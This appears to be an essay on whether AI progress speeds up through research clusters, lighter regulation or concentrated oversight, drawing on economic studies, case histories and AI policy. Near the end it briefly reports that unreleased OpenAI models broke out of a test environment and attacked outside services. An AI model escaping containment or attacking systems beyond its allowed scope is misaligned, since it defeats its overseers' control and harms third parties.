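Moretti found that output per inventor rises with cluster size raised to a small power, called the elasticity. The working paper of the same title, Moretti (2019), estimates the elasticity at 0.0662, so an inventor in a cluster that is 10% larger produces about 0.66% more patents a year. Doubling the cluster raises output per inventor by about 4.7% (2^0.0662 ≈ 1.047).

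The effect can still be large because clusters differ enormously in size. In 2007 the San Francisco Bay Area had about 866 times as many inventors in computer science as the median cluster, Gainesville in Florida. By the same formula, an inventor who moved from Gainesville to the Bay Area would produce about 56% more patents.

Kodak's decline in Rochester, New York, provided a separate test. In 1996 the company employed about half of the city's inventors. Digital cameras then destroyed the market for film, and the number of Kodak inventors in Rochester fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 in 2007. Moretti studied inventors who were in Rochester in 1996 but did not work for Kodak or in photography, so the fall in demand for film should not have directly affected them much. The city's cluster shrank by 49% relative to other cities, and these inventors' output fell by about 21% relative to that of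 inventors elsewhere.

An effect that large is a little suspicious, because an elasticity of 0.0662 implies that halving a cluster should reduce output per inventor by less than 5%. The inventors in this comparison had patented in both 1996 and 2007, and Moretti expected such inventors to be more sensitive to cluster size. But something else may also have reduced output in Rochester. Xerox, another big employer there, was in trouble too, although leaving out its inventors made little difference in a simpler version of the comparison.

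Moretti used two further tests to check whether large clusters caused the higher output. One followed inventors who moved between cities. If promising inventors were moving to large clusters when their careers were already taking off, their output should have started rising before the move. He found that it rose in the year of the move and not earlier.

The other test dealt with local causes that might affect both cluster size and output, such as a subsidy that attracts biotechnology companies to a city and also buys them better equipment. To find changes in cluster size that were unrelated to local conditions, Moretti predicted them from how much the city's other employers were hiring elsewhere. If Microsoft had a few inventors in Boston and was hiring elsewhere in the country, it would probably expand in Boston too, for reasons unrelated to Boston. Economists call such a predictor an *instrument*.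 Using it gave estimates similar to those of the simpler method.

### What spreading inventors evenly would cost

Moretti used the elasticity to calculate what would happen if every city had the same number of inventors in each field. As a simplified example, suppose 90 researchers work in one city and 10 in another, and 40 of the 90 move so that each city has 50. The 10 who started in the small city become about 11% more productive, while the 90 who started in the large one become about 4% less productive. Total output falls by 2.5%, because far more people lose than gain.

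The loss is greater across the whole country. Moretti estimated that spreading inventors evenly would reduce the number of American patents by 11.07%, with a fall of 13% in computer science and 15% in semiconductors. If progress were proportional to patents, it would move at about 89% of its current pace without clustering, so a ten-year wait would become about 11.2 years. By this estimate, clustering makes the same inventors about 12% more productive. With *λ* at 0.5, a field would need about 26% more researchers for the same speedup.

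The effect seems to depend on having many neighbours rather than any particular one. Moretti estimates that Microsoft's presence made computer scientists at other Seattle companies 8% more productive, because it employed so many of the inventors there. Hewlett-Packard's presence made those at other companies in the much larger Bay Area cluster only 0.07% more productive. If these figures carry over to AI, one frontier company could leave the Bay Area or shut down without much reducing the benefit its neighbours get from being there.

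The estimate also applies only to prolific inventors. When Moretti included everyone who had ever filed a patent, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. He attributed this to a gap in the data, which don't record inventors in years when they file no patents. This gap mostly affects people who patent rarely.

### Wiebe's correction

The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving relied on Moretti's article in its work on housing policy, since expensive housing keeps people out of productive cities. It hired the economist Michael Wiebe to do a small extension of the study. In a blog post, *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe describes finding ten problems with the study, two of them serious. Wiebe (2026) sets these out in a comment that has the same title as Moretti's article and was accepted by the same journal.

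The first serious problem is in Moretti's analysis of inventors who moved. Measuring the effect of a move requires comparing the size of the cluster an inventor left with the size of the one they joined, and seeing how their patenting changed afterwards. According to Wiebe's appendix, Moretti's code instead estimated the crucial figure, for the year of the move, from cluster sizes in every year. The jump in Moretti's graph therefore reflected the general correlation between cluster size and patenting, which the test was supposed to check. When Wiebe used the change in cluster size caused by the move, he found no effect.

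The instrument failed because of a sorting error. Moretti's method required the yearly change in a company's staff within the same city. The data were not sorted by city, so the code subtracted one city's figure from another's. With the error fixed, the estimates were no longer statistically significant.

Clusters may still have an effect despite these null results. Wiebe points out that the data may contain moves that never happened, because the code sometimes treats two people as one. For example, if a father and son share a name and file patents in different cities, the record may show a single inventor who moved. Comparing output before and after such a "move" doesn't measure the effect of clusters, and enough cases like this would pull the estimate towards zero and hide a real effect.

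The correlation between cluster size and patenting remains. In Wiebe's reconstructed data the elasticity is 0.0588, only slightly lower than Moretti's, which varies between 0.0662 and 0.0676 because his code produces a slightly different dataset each time it runs. None of the ten problems concerns the fall in output in Rochester, so that fall is the best evidence in the original article that clusters cause higher output. But Rochester is a single city, and it had other troubles at the time.

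Wiebe also reversed Moretti's finding about quality. Moretti had reported that later patents cite the work of inventors in large clusters more often. He used the logarithm of citation counts and, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, added 0.00001 to every count. This gives huge weight to the difference between no citations and one. Wiebe used a method that treats the step from zero to one like the step from one to two, and found that doubling a cluster's size goes with about 5% fewer citations per patent. Companies in large clusters may be filing weak patents to use in lawsuits, in which case some of the extra output that Moretti measured is not discovery.

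A correction to Moretti's estimates strengthens the case for clusters. He had found roughly the same elasticity in clusters of every size, but his code left out terms that the comparison needed. With them included, the elasticity is 0.019 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.143 in the largest quarter. Spreading inventors evenly would then cause far larger losses, because it would break up the clusters where neighbours seem to help most. The corrected losses are below, with the effect each would have on a ten-year wait if patents measured progress.

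| Estimate | Loss from spreading inventors evenly | Ten-year wait becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Moretti | 11% | 11.2 years |
| Wiebe, top inventors, clusters ranked within each field and year | 24% | 13.1 years |
| Wiebe, top inventors, all clusters ranked together | 35% | 15.4 years |
| Wiebe, all inventors, patents weighted by citations | 12% | 11.4 years |
| No causal effect | 0% | 10 years |

Every row except the last assumes that larger clusters cause higher output, and the corrected tests failed to show that they do. Wiebe advises against "updat[ing] too much on this paper", which seems right because the best-known measurement of the cluster effect is now compatible with any delay from zero to several years.

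The American Economic Review's contents list for July 2026 includes Wiebe's comment but no reply from Moretti. According to Wiebe's post, Moretti never answered a 2023 email about the event study, but later refereed the comment and gave useful feedback.

Even if the correlation is causal, less prolific inventors may not benefit. For the nine-tenths of inventors outside Moretti's main sample, Wiebe found that a larger cluster goes with slightly lower output, with an elasticity of about −0.03. He suggests they are being crowded out. AI research may be more like Moretti's main sample if a few exceptional people produce most of the important advances, but then doubling a cluster by hiring ordinary researchers would probably not bring the full gain.

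Other work raises doubts about whether clusters help because researchers are close together. Giroud, Liu and Mueller (2024), in *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, found that research in large clusters benefits the rest of the economy more than research in small ones. They attributed this to large clusters' links with other clusters, through companies that do research in several places, rather than to knowledge passing between neighbours. On their account, a company with laboratories in London, Toronto and San Francisco could spread ideas about as well as researchers working near each other do.

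Governments have also struggled to create the effect on purpose. *Does Light Touch Cluster Policy Work?* (2019), an evaluation of a British programme to promote the Tech City technology cluster, found that the area became bigger and denser but that the effect on companies' productivity was mixed. Most of the changes had begun before the programme did. Many successful clusters started by accident. Moretti recounts that Microsoft moved from Albuquerque to Seattle in 1979 because Bill Gates and Paul Allen wanted to be near their families, although Albuquerque then had the more developed software industry.

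### When scientists suddenly leave or arrive

Economists can more easily tell cause from correlation when scientists leave or arrive for reasons unrelated to their colleagues' work. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars from German universities. Within two years, physics and chemistry had lost about 13% of their researchers and mathematics about 18%, including Albert Einstein and John von Neumann. Some departments lost several of their best people while others lost nobody, so Fabian Waldinger could compare the scientists who stayed behind in the two kinds of department.

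In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. If scientists in the same department make each other more productive, those who lost the most colleagues should have published less afterwards. He found no such effect, even when the colleagues who left were very good scientists. He also found none when he counted only colleagues with the same specialism, such as theoretical physics.

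In an earlier version of the paper, Waldinger (2009) found that losing a co-author of average quality did make a scientist less productive, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. Many of these co-authors worked at other universities. Losing a co-author with whom the scientist had published nothing for four years had no effect. This was long before email, though scientists wrote to each other constantly.

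Waldinger's result is the strongest evidence against the simple view that ideas spread through casual contact between colleagues, but it is weaker evidence against clusters of companies. A German professor of the 1930s could not easily move to a better-paid post nearby or found a company with a colleague, so two of the main ways in which a cluster is supposed to help were largely missing. Senior scientists also had contacts all over the country. According to another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, the quality of a department mattered a great deal to its PhD students, who had not yet built up a network. A cluster may therefore speed discovery through the researchers it trains, an effect that takes years to appear.

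The departments themselves suffered badly from the dismissals. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varies), and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The most eminent scientists were especially hard to replace because they attracted other good people.

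That explains why a university or a country should want star scientists, but it doesn't show that clusters speed up science overall. If a star attracts ten good researchers to one city, other places lose those ten. Total discovery rises only if the ten do better work together than they would apart, and Waldinger's study of colleagues found no sign of that among established professors.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) found similar results in *Superstar Extinction*, a study of 112 leading life scientists who died in the middle of productive careers. Their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close a collaborator's ideas were to those of the scientist who died than on whether the two had worked in the same place.

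Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field while outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders apparently hesitate to challenge a leader who is still alive. This is a drawback of gathering a field around a few dominant people, and counting only insiders' papers would not reveal it.

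Some of the chemists whom the Nazis dismissed went to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, found that American patenting rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The growth came from new people whom the émigrés attracted to those fields, rather than from higher productivity among the American inventors already working in them.

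When Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States after 1991, American mathematicians with overlapping specialities published less, Borjas and Doran (2012) found in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. Some of these Americans moved to less prestigious universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the decline, but there was little sign that total output had grown much.

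Money probably explains much of the difference. Universities had a limited number of posts in mathematics, so a brilliant arrival could take a job that an American would otherwise have had. Chemical companies could hire more people when a field became promising. AI is closer to chemistry here, because investors will pay for more researchers, so a famous arrival is more likely to add to a laboratory's work than to displace somebody. In both mathematics and chemistry, though, the arrivals brought knowledge that their new colleagues lacked, which is different from moving people who already read each other's papers into the same city.

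### Where deep learning came from

AI's history fits the cluster argument badly at first and better later. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, trains networks of simple connected units to recognise patterns in data. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, most AI researchers thought it unpromising. A few small groups in different cities kept working on it, including Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Yann LeCun's, first at Bell Labs in New Jersey and later at New York University. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Munich and Lugano, published a design for networks with a longer memory, which companies later used for speech recognition and translation.

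None of these places was the centre of the computer industry. Their distance from it may have helped, because people surrounded by sceptics find it hard to get jobs and students. In Jones's terms, scattered groups duplicate each other less if they disagree about what is worth trying. If all AI researchers had worked in one city and competed for the same funding, the majority might have crowded out the idea that eventually succeeded. That is speculation, but it fits Azoulay and colleagues' finding that outsiders bring in new approaches once the dominant figures have gone.

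The groups were in contact with each other. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a programme, led by Hinton, that brought researchers from Toronto, Montreal, New York and elsewhere together for regular workshops. The programme resembled the networks of collaborators in Waldinger's and Azoulay's studies more than it did Silicon Valley, because people who shared an unpopular idea met often enough to help each other but worked at separate universities.

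In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in a competition to identify objects in photographs. The correct label was missing from their network's first five guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. They worked in Toronto with two graphics cards, but they could use what the Silicon Valley cluster had produced. The cards came from Nvidia, a company there, and the photographs came from a database that Fei-Fei Li had started at Princeton and continued at Stanford.

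Companies then brought researchers together. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook hired LeCun. Most American frontier companies now have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. Progress was very fast after 2012, but it's hard to credit this to researchers being near each other, because the companies also gave them far more chips, data and money than any university could.

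The best evidence for clusters in this period is the invention of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Bengio's group in Montreal developed its central technique, attention, in 2014. Eight researchers, most of them at Google in California, built a whole network around it in 2017. In a 2024 *Wired* article, Steven Levy reported that one of them, Noam Shazeer, joined the project after overhearing colleagues discuss it as he walked past, and that his work greatly improved the system. By 2023 all eight had left Google, most of them to found companies, and no non-compete clause prevented those in California from doing so.

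## The case that breakthroughs come where rules are lighter

California's rule on non-compete clauses may have helped discovery by restricting companies. But many writers on technology think that restrictions usually hinder it, and that breakthroughs come where people least need permission. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, has made this case in most detail. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2016), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow.

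The opposite policy is the *precautionary principle*, under which developers must first show that an invention is harmless. Thierer objects that officials notice the harm an invention does but not the inventions that a rule prevented. A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly argues that the long-run harm of a rule includes every project that nobody starts because of it. This is a fair point, but nobody can count inventions that never existed, so supporters of lighter rules argue mainly from examples.

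Thierer accepts precautionary rules, such as limits on owning uranium, where harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He also thinks caution is easier to defend for genetic experiments and human cloning. At the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) testified that AI should have the freedom the early internet had, and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. But he also wanted federal bodies to oversee those models' safety. Someone who accepted Roussel and colleagues' figure of 15% for the risk of catastrophe could share most of Thierer's principles and still want strict rules.

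### How light rules could speed discovery

The simplest way lighter rules speed up research is by reducing the time spent waiting for approval. The number of approvals can matter more than how long each one takes. Suppose a researcher needs to run ten experiments, each of which takes three months and depends on the one before. If a regulator takes a month to approve each experiment, the work takes 40 months instead of 30. If the regulator takes a month to approve the laboratory once, the work takes 31 months.

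Light rules also lower fixed costs, which burden small companies most. A legal bill of $500,000 takes a quarter of a start-up's $2 million budget but only 0.025% of a $2 billion one. ECAEF, a European free-market foundation, argues in *How America risks regulating itself out of AI leadership* that such costs protect dominant firms and keep out new ideas. If the costs drive start-ups away, fewer independent projects remain and the expected wait for a breakthrough grows, as in Loury's model. The effect is small if those start-ups never had a real chance of making one, which is likely when a project needs billions of dollars' worth of chips.

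A country with lighter rules can also allow experiments that others forbid. The gain from lighter rules could be largest here, because nobody learns the result of an experiment that every country bans. It takes only one country to allow the experiment, which is also why a single permissive country worries people who think it is too dangerous to run.

Finally, people and money can move. In the 2018 blog post *The Economist on Innovation Arbitrage*, published by the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer defines "innovation arbitrage" as the movement of ideas, innovations or operations to places whose laws are more hospitable to entrepreneurs. Amazon, for example, warned American regulators that it would take more of its drone research abroad if it couldn't soon test outdoors. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company had refused to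 apply for a testing permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In 2018 one of them killed a pedestrian there, and Arizona suspended the tests. Uber sold the project two years later.

Companies can make these moves without relocating most of their work. After the US Food and Drug Administration ordered the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports in 2013, the company began selling them in Britain but stayed in California. An article on the website Human Progress compares AI start-ups to shipowners who register their vessels in Panama or Liberia for the easier rules. But a ship can change its flag and keep its crew and routes, and an AI company could likewise register in Estonia while keeping its researchers and chips in San Francisco.

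A government can also stop a company from leaving. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues that export controls and asset freezes would cripple a company that tried to leave against the US government's wishes, and that nobody could move hundreds of staff in secret.

Moving researchers to a new place changes, by itself, only where a discovery happens. The discovery comes sooner only if they get enough extra work done there to make up for the time they lost moving.

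### Which places count as less regulated

"Where rules are lighter" can mean at least four kinds of place, and people who make the claim don't always specify which.

"Where rules are lighter" can mean countries with light regulation. The Human Progress article recommends Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador, so on this reading the most advanced AI should eventually come from countries like these. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however, all have their headquarters in California.

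Rules can also be lighter in a new industry that the law has not reached. A bank and a software start-up on the same street can face very different rules. Thierer told Congress that American lawmakers let digital technology be "born free". If this version of the argument is right, breakthroughs will come in new fields, in whatever country the experts already live.

A government can also shield projects it favours from regulation. Officials can suspend some rules for a trial period, an arrangement called a *regulatory sandbox*, or the law can protect a whole field. In 2004, for example, California's voters added a right to conduct stem cell research to the state constitution. A country with strict rules can shield projects as easily as one with light rules, so on this version of the argument, breakthroughs come where a government most wants to win. This version is therefore hard to separate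 from the argument about rivalry.

The last kind is a secret or military programme that is exempt from civilian rules. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes systems that governments or private companies sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but left this exclusion unchanged.

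The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a company also sells its battlefield system to hospitals, the Act applies to the civilian use. According to a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice.

The exemption also gives military researchers less of a head start than it appears to, because Article 2 exempts civilian research, testing and development as well, until somebody puts the system on the market or into service. Civilian tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. A European military laboratory is therefore freer than a civilian one mainly in how it can use what it builds. The secrecy that can slow research under rivalry may also delay a military programme as much as a regulator would.

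### The commercial internet

The internet is the favourite example of people who want lighter rules. It grew out of the ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department funded and that users could not use for business. Thierer quotes a 1982 handbook in which MIT warned students that commercial email was "both anti-social and illegal". In the early 1990s the government opened the internet to commerce. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted. In 1997 the White House told governments to let private companies lead, in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, and in 1998 Congress blocked discriminatory taxes on the internet. American companies went on to dominate the industry.

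The dates of these policies fit the growth of internet business better than they fit the inventions behind it. Ray Tomlinson sent the first email between computers over the ARPANET in 1971. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design of the internet's basic protocol in 1974. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web around 1990 at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva funded by European governments. Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, came from a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois in 1993. Amazon, Netscape and eBay all existed before Congress passed the 1996 law. In its 1997 framework, the White House acknowledged that government had helped finance the early internet, though it credited private companies with most of the expansion.

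American policy in the 1990s is therefore good evidence that light rules help a technology spread, but weaker evidence that they help people invent it. Thierer's strongest point is the end of the ban on business use of the internet, which let many thousands of people try ideas that academics and civil servants had not pursued. Some of those ideas, such as searching the whole web in under a second, needed new computer science.

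Regulation also helped open the network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission ordered AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, to let customers connect other companies' equipment to its lines. Without that decision, AT&T might have controlled who could sell a modem. Businesses in the 1990s also wanted some law. According to the 1997 framework, many were wary of trading online because they feared new taxes and regulations, but also because the internet lacked a predictable legal environment.

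### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

In 1998 James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists had to destroy embryos to obtain them, and in August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private money, but The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reported that doing so required a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told the magazine that he was limiting his effort in the field.

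Some research on human embryonic stem cells did go abroad. Roger Pedersen left San Francisco for Cambridge, England, in 2001, and Singapore recruited foreign biologists to Biopolis, a research park that opened in 2003. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues counted 1,847 papers on these cells published between 1999 and 2010 in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (2015). They compared them with papers on other stem cells and on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that was new at about the same time and faced no such limits.

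| Authors based in | Share of papers on human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Britain | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Singapore | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| Countries with constrained policies, such as Germany and Japan | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Singapore did far better in this field than in the other two, and Britain did slightly better. But American scientists still wrote more than four times as many papers in it as British scientists, and did at least as well as in the unrestricted fields.

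Economists disagree about how much the limits hurt American stem cell research. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared citations to the field's founding papers with citations to founding papers on RNA interference, and estimated that American output fell 35–40% below its expected level. Most of the fall came between 2001 and 2003, and elite universities and teams with foreign partners led the recovery.

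Vakili and colleagues found only a brief lag and no significant effect overall. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, also found no decline in the American contribution. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research*, found that the American share of papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008. The 22% figure means little, because scientists worldwide published only 42 papers in the five years after Thomson's discovery.

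These findings can be reconciled because most of the papers came out after 2003, so a sharp early fall barely shows in a count that runs to 2010. American laboratories probably lost a couple of years of normal growth because of the funding limits, at a time when the field was tiny.

Companies suffered too, although the limits did not apply to their own money. Huang and Jong (2014), in *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, tracked 633 commercial cell therapy projects worldwide. After the limits, American companies became less likely than foreign ones to start projects, and more of the projects they did start failed. Huang and Jong attribute this to companies' reliance on publicly funded universities for ideas and know-how. If they are right, the harm came from the loss of public money, which differs from the harm that Thierer expects from rules.

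Important discoveries did not reliably come from the permissive countries. The greatest advance of the decade came from Japan, which Vakili and colleagues class as constrained. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave like embryonic stem cells. The next year they did the same with human cells, as did Thomson's group in Wisconsin. The method needs no embryos, so the controversy over embryos may have encouraged people to look for it. In South Korea, which had flexible rules, Hwang Woo-suk faked results he published in 2004 and 2005 on stem cells from cloned human embryos, which became the field's worst scandal.

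Britain did not regulate stem cell research lightly either. *Globalization of Stem Cell Science* describes its approach as "permissive but highly regulated", with strict licences for cell lines. British scientists could do experiments that German law banned, but only with a regulator's approval.

### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge cluster

A generation earlier, biologists had restricted their own research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco showed how to copy foreign genes in bacteria by a fairly simple method,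 and many laboratories could soon have tried similar experiments.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would add genes from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but scientists generally respected it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work and to match precautions to risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait.

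In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American academic biology, issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, which resembles a laboratory for the deadliest viruses. Universities had to comply to keep their grants, but compliance was voluntary for companies, although many said they would follow the guidelines.

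When Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings. In July 1976 the city council halted all P3 and P4 research in the city. A board of residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, spent months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the research with some safeguards beyond the NIH's. The council agreed, and in February 1977, after a halt of about seven months, it passed the first American city law on recombinant DNA research.

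The federal guidelines did slow some researchers down, and the race to make human insulin in bacteria is the best evidence for Thierer's view. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to copy the natural human gene, for which the guidelines required P4 containment. They took the work to a British government laboratory at Porton Down, where contamination ruined the experiment. By then Genentech, a start-up that Boyer had co-founded near San Francisco, had succeeded with a gene that chemists at the City of Hope hospital had built from scratch. The guidelines demanded much less for synthetic genes and did not bind private companies. The journalist Stephen Hall tells the story in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987).

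Cambridge nevertheless became one of the largest biotechnology clusters in the world. In 1981 the city extended its ordinance to companies. Biogen, which Gilbert had co-founded, opened laboratories in the city the next year, and Genzyme, Vertex and Moderna were later based there. The ordinance may have helped, because companies knew which permits they needed and could plan for them, and residents who had helped write the rules had less reason to fight each new building.

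But the ordinance was probably not Cambridge's main attraction. Harvard and MIT trained the scientists, the NIH paid for much of their research, and there was cheap industrial land next to MIT. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms, and Congress let universities own patents from government-funded research. Both changes gave investors more reason to fund biotechnology. The NIH also relaxed its guidelines from the end of the 1970s, as experience showed that most experiments were safer than people had feared. Strict rules delay research much less when regulators loosen them as they learn more.

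### The gene-edited twins

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. When they were embryos, he had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to alter their *CCR5* gene, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited such experiments but carried no clear criminal penalty, and investigators later found that he had forged his ethics approval. Shenzhen therefore had weak enforcement more than light rules.

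Scientists learned little from the experiment. Others had invented CRISPR, and a team in Guangzhou had edited human embryos in the laboratory in 2015. The changes in the twins did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and they may have differed from cell to cell. Doctors already had simpler ways to stop the twins' father, who had HIV, from passing it on. No scientific journal published the work.

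A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Allowing a forbidden experiment brings a discovery sooner only if the ban was the last obstacle. In this case, embryo editing was not yet precise enough to be useful, and the experiment may have delayed better work by alarming governments.

### Did light rules draw the work?

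Outright bans had the clearest effect in these cases. Countries with constrained policies had a share of embryonic stem cell papers less than half their share of papers in the comparison fields. Rules that attached conditions to research had much milder effects. British scientists did well under strict licences, and Cambridge attracted biotechnology companies even though they needed permits.

Money, universities and markets explain more of the successes. Huang and Jong report that in 2012 venture capitalists put $104 million into new biotechnology companies in Silicon Valley, while the NIH gave $258 million to the region's three research universities and another $41 million to its start-ups. *The Evolution of U.S. Entrepreneurial and Innovation Ecosystems in Artificial Intelligence* (Hong, Hsu and Subramanian, 2024) examines why some AI founders move to another place to start a company. It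 tests whether venture capital, specialised workers and knowledge from nearby firms attract them, but does not test light regulation.

Thierer could reply that investors put money where the law gives them a chance to profit, so light rules are partly responsible for the investment. That may well be true of the American internet companies, but it is hard to check because the United States had light rules, rich investors and a huge market all at once.

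The American states offer a better test, because after 2001 they all faced the same federal limits on stem cell funding, but only some responded with money of their own. Five states, including California and Massachusetts, began to pay for the research in 2005 or 2006, and two more followed. Vakili and colleagues found that the number of papers followed similar trends in all the states until about 2007. It then climbed steeply in the five early states, recovered in the two later ones, and fell in the states that never paid. The federal limits cannot explain this gap because they applied everywhere, though the early states also had some of the strongest universities, which probably accounts for part of it.

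## The case that concentration makes oversight easier

In 1976 the Cambridge city council could halt the riskier research on recombinant DNA because it knew who wanted to do it and where. To enforce any rule, regulators have to know whom it binds and what to inspect. Both are easier to establish when a few companies do most of the work, at a few sites and with a few suppliers, so people who want governments to oversee AI, or slow it down, often see the field's concentration as an advantage worth protecting.

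### A small number of companies

A small group can usually reach an agreement more easily than a large one, and keep it longer. Among *n* companies, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might fall out, which is 10 pairs for five companies and 1,225 for fifty. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^*n*, or 77% for five companies and 8% for fifty. In practice, a company that catches a rival cheating may well cheat too, so one defection can end the agreement.

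Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five of the top developers each used the equivalent of between about 600,000 (SpaceXAI) and 1.7 million (OpenAI) of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. A regulator could therefore also check the cloud company's own records of what a developer used, and the cloud company can cut that developer off. The regulator would have few big cloud companies to check, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

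But Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the frontier companies probably use less than half of AI compute. An agreement among five developers would therefore leave plenty of chips for a newcomer to rent, unless it also bound the chips' owners.

### What one legislature can reach

Most American frontier companies are based around San Francisco, so California can regulate them with a single law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed such a law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

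SB 53 applies to very few companies. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains these definitions.

However, a state with many customers can regulate AI companies based outside its borders by setting conditions for selling to those customers. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), although the leading companies have their headquarters elsewhere. Location matters more for protecting whistleblowers, because a state's employment law mainly covers people who work there. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to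 SB 53 had narrowed who qualifies for protection.

A government can also have authority over a company without having strict rules for it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the attack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required safety tests, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

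California could also lose some of its power over these companies. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill, not yet formally introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

### Counting chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. A government can keep a chip from a buyer, whereas anybody can copy an algorithm. Very few companies can make these chips, and inspectors can count them and look up how fast they are.

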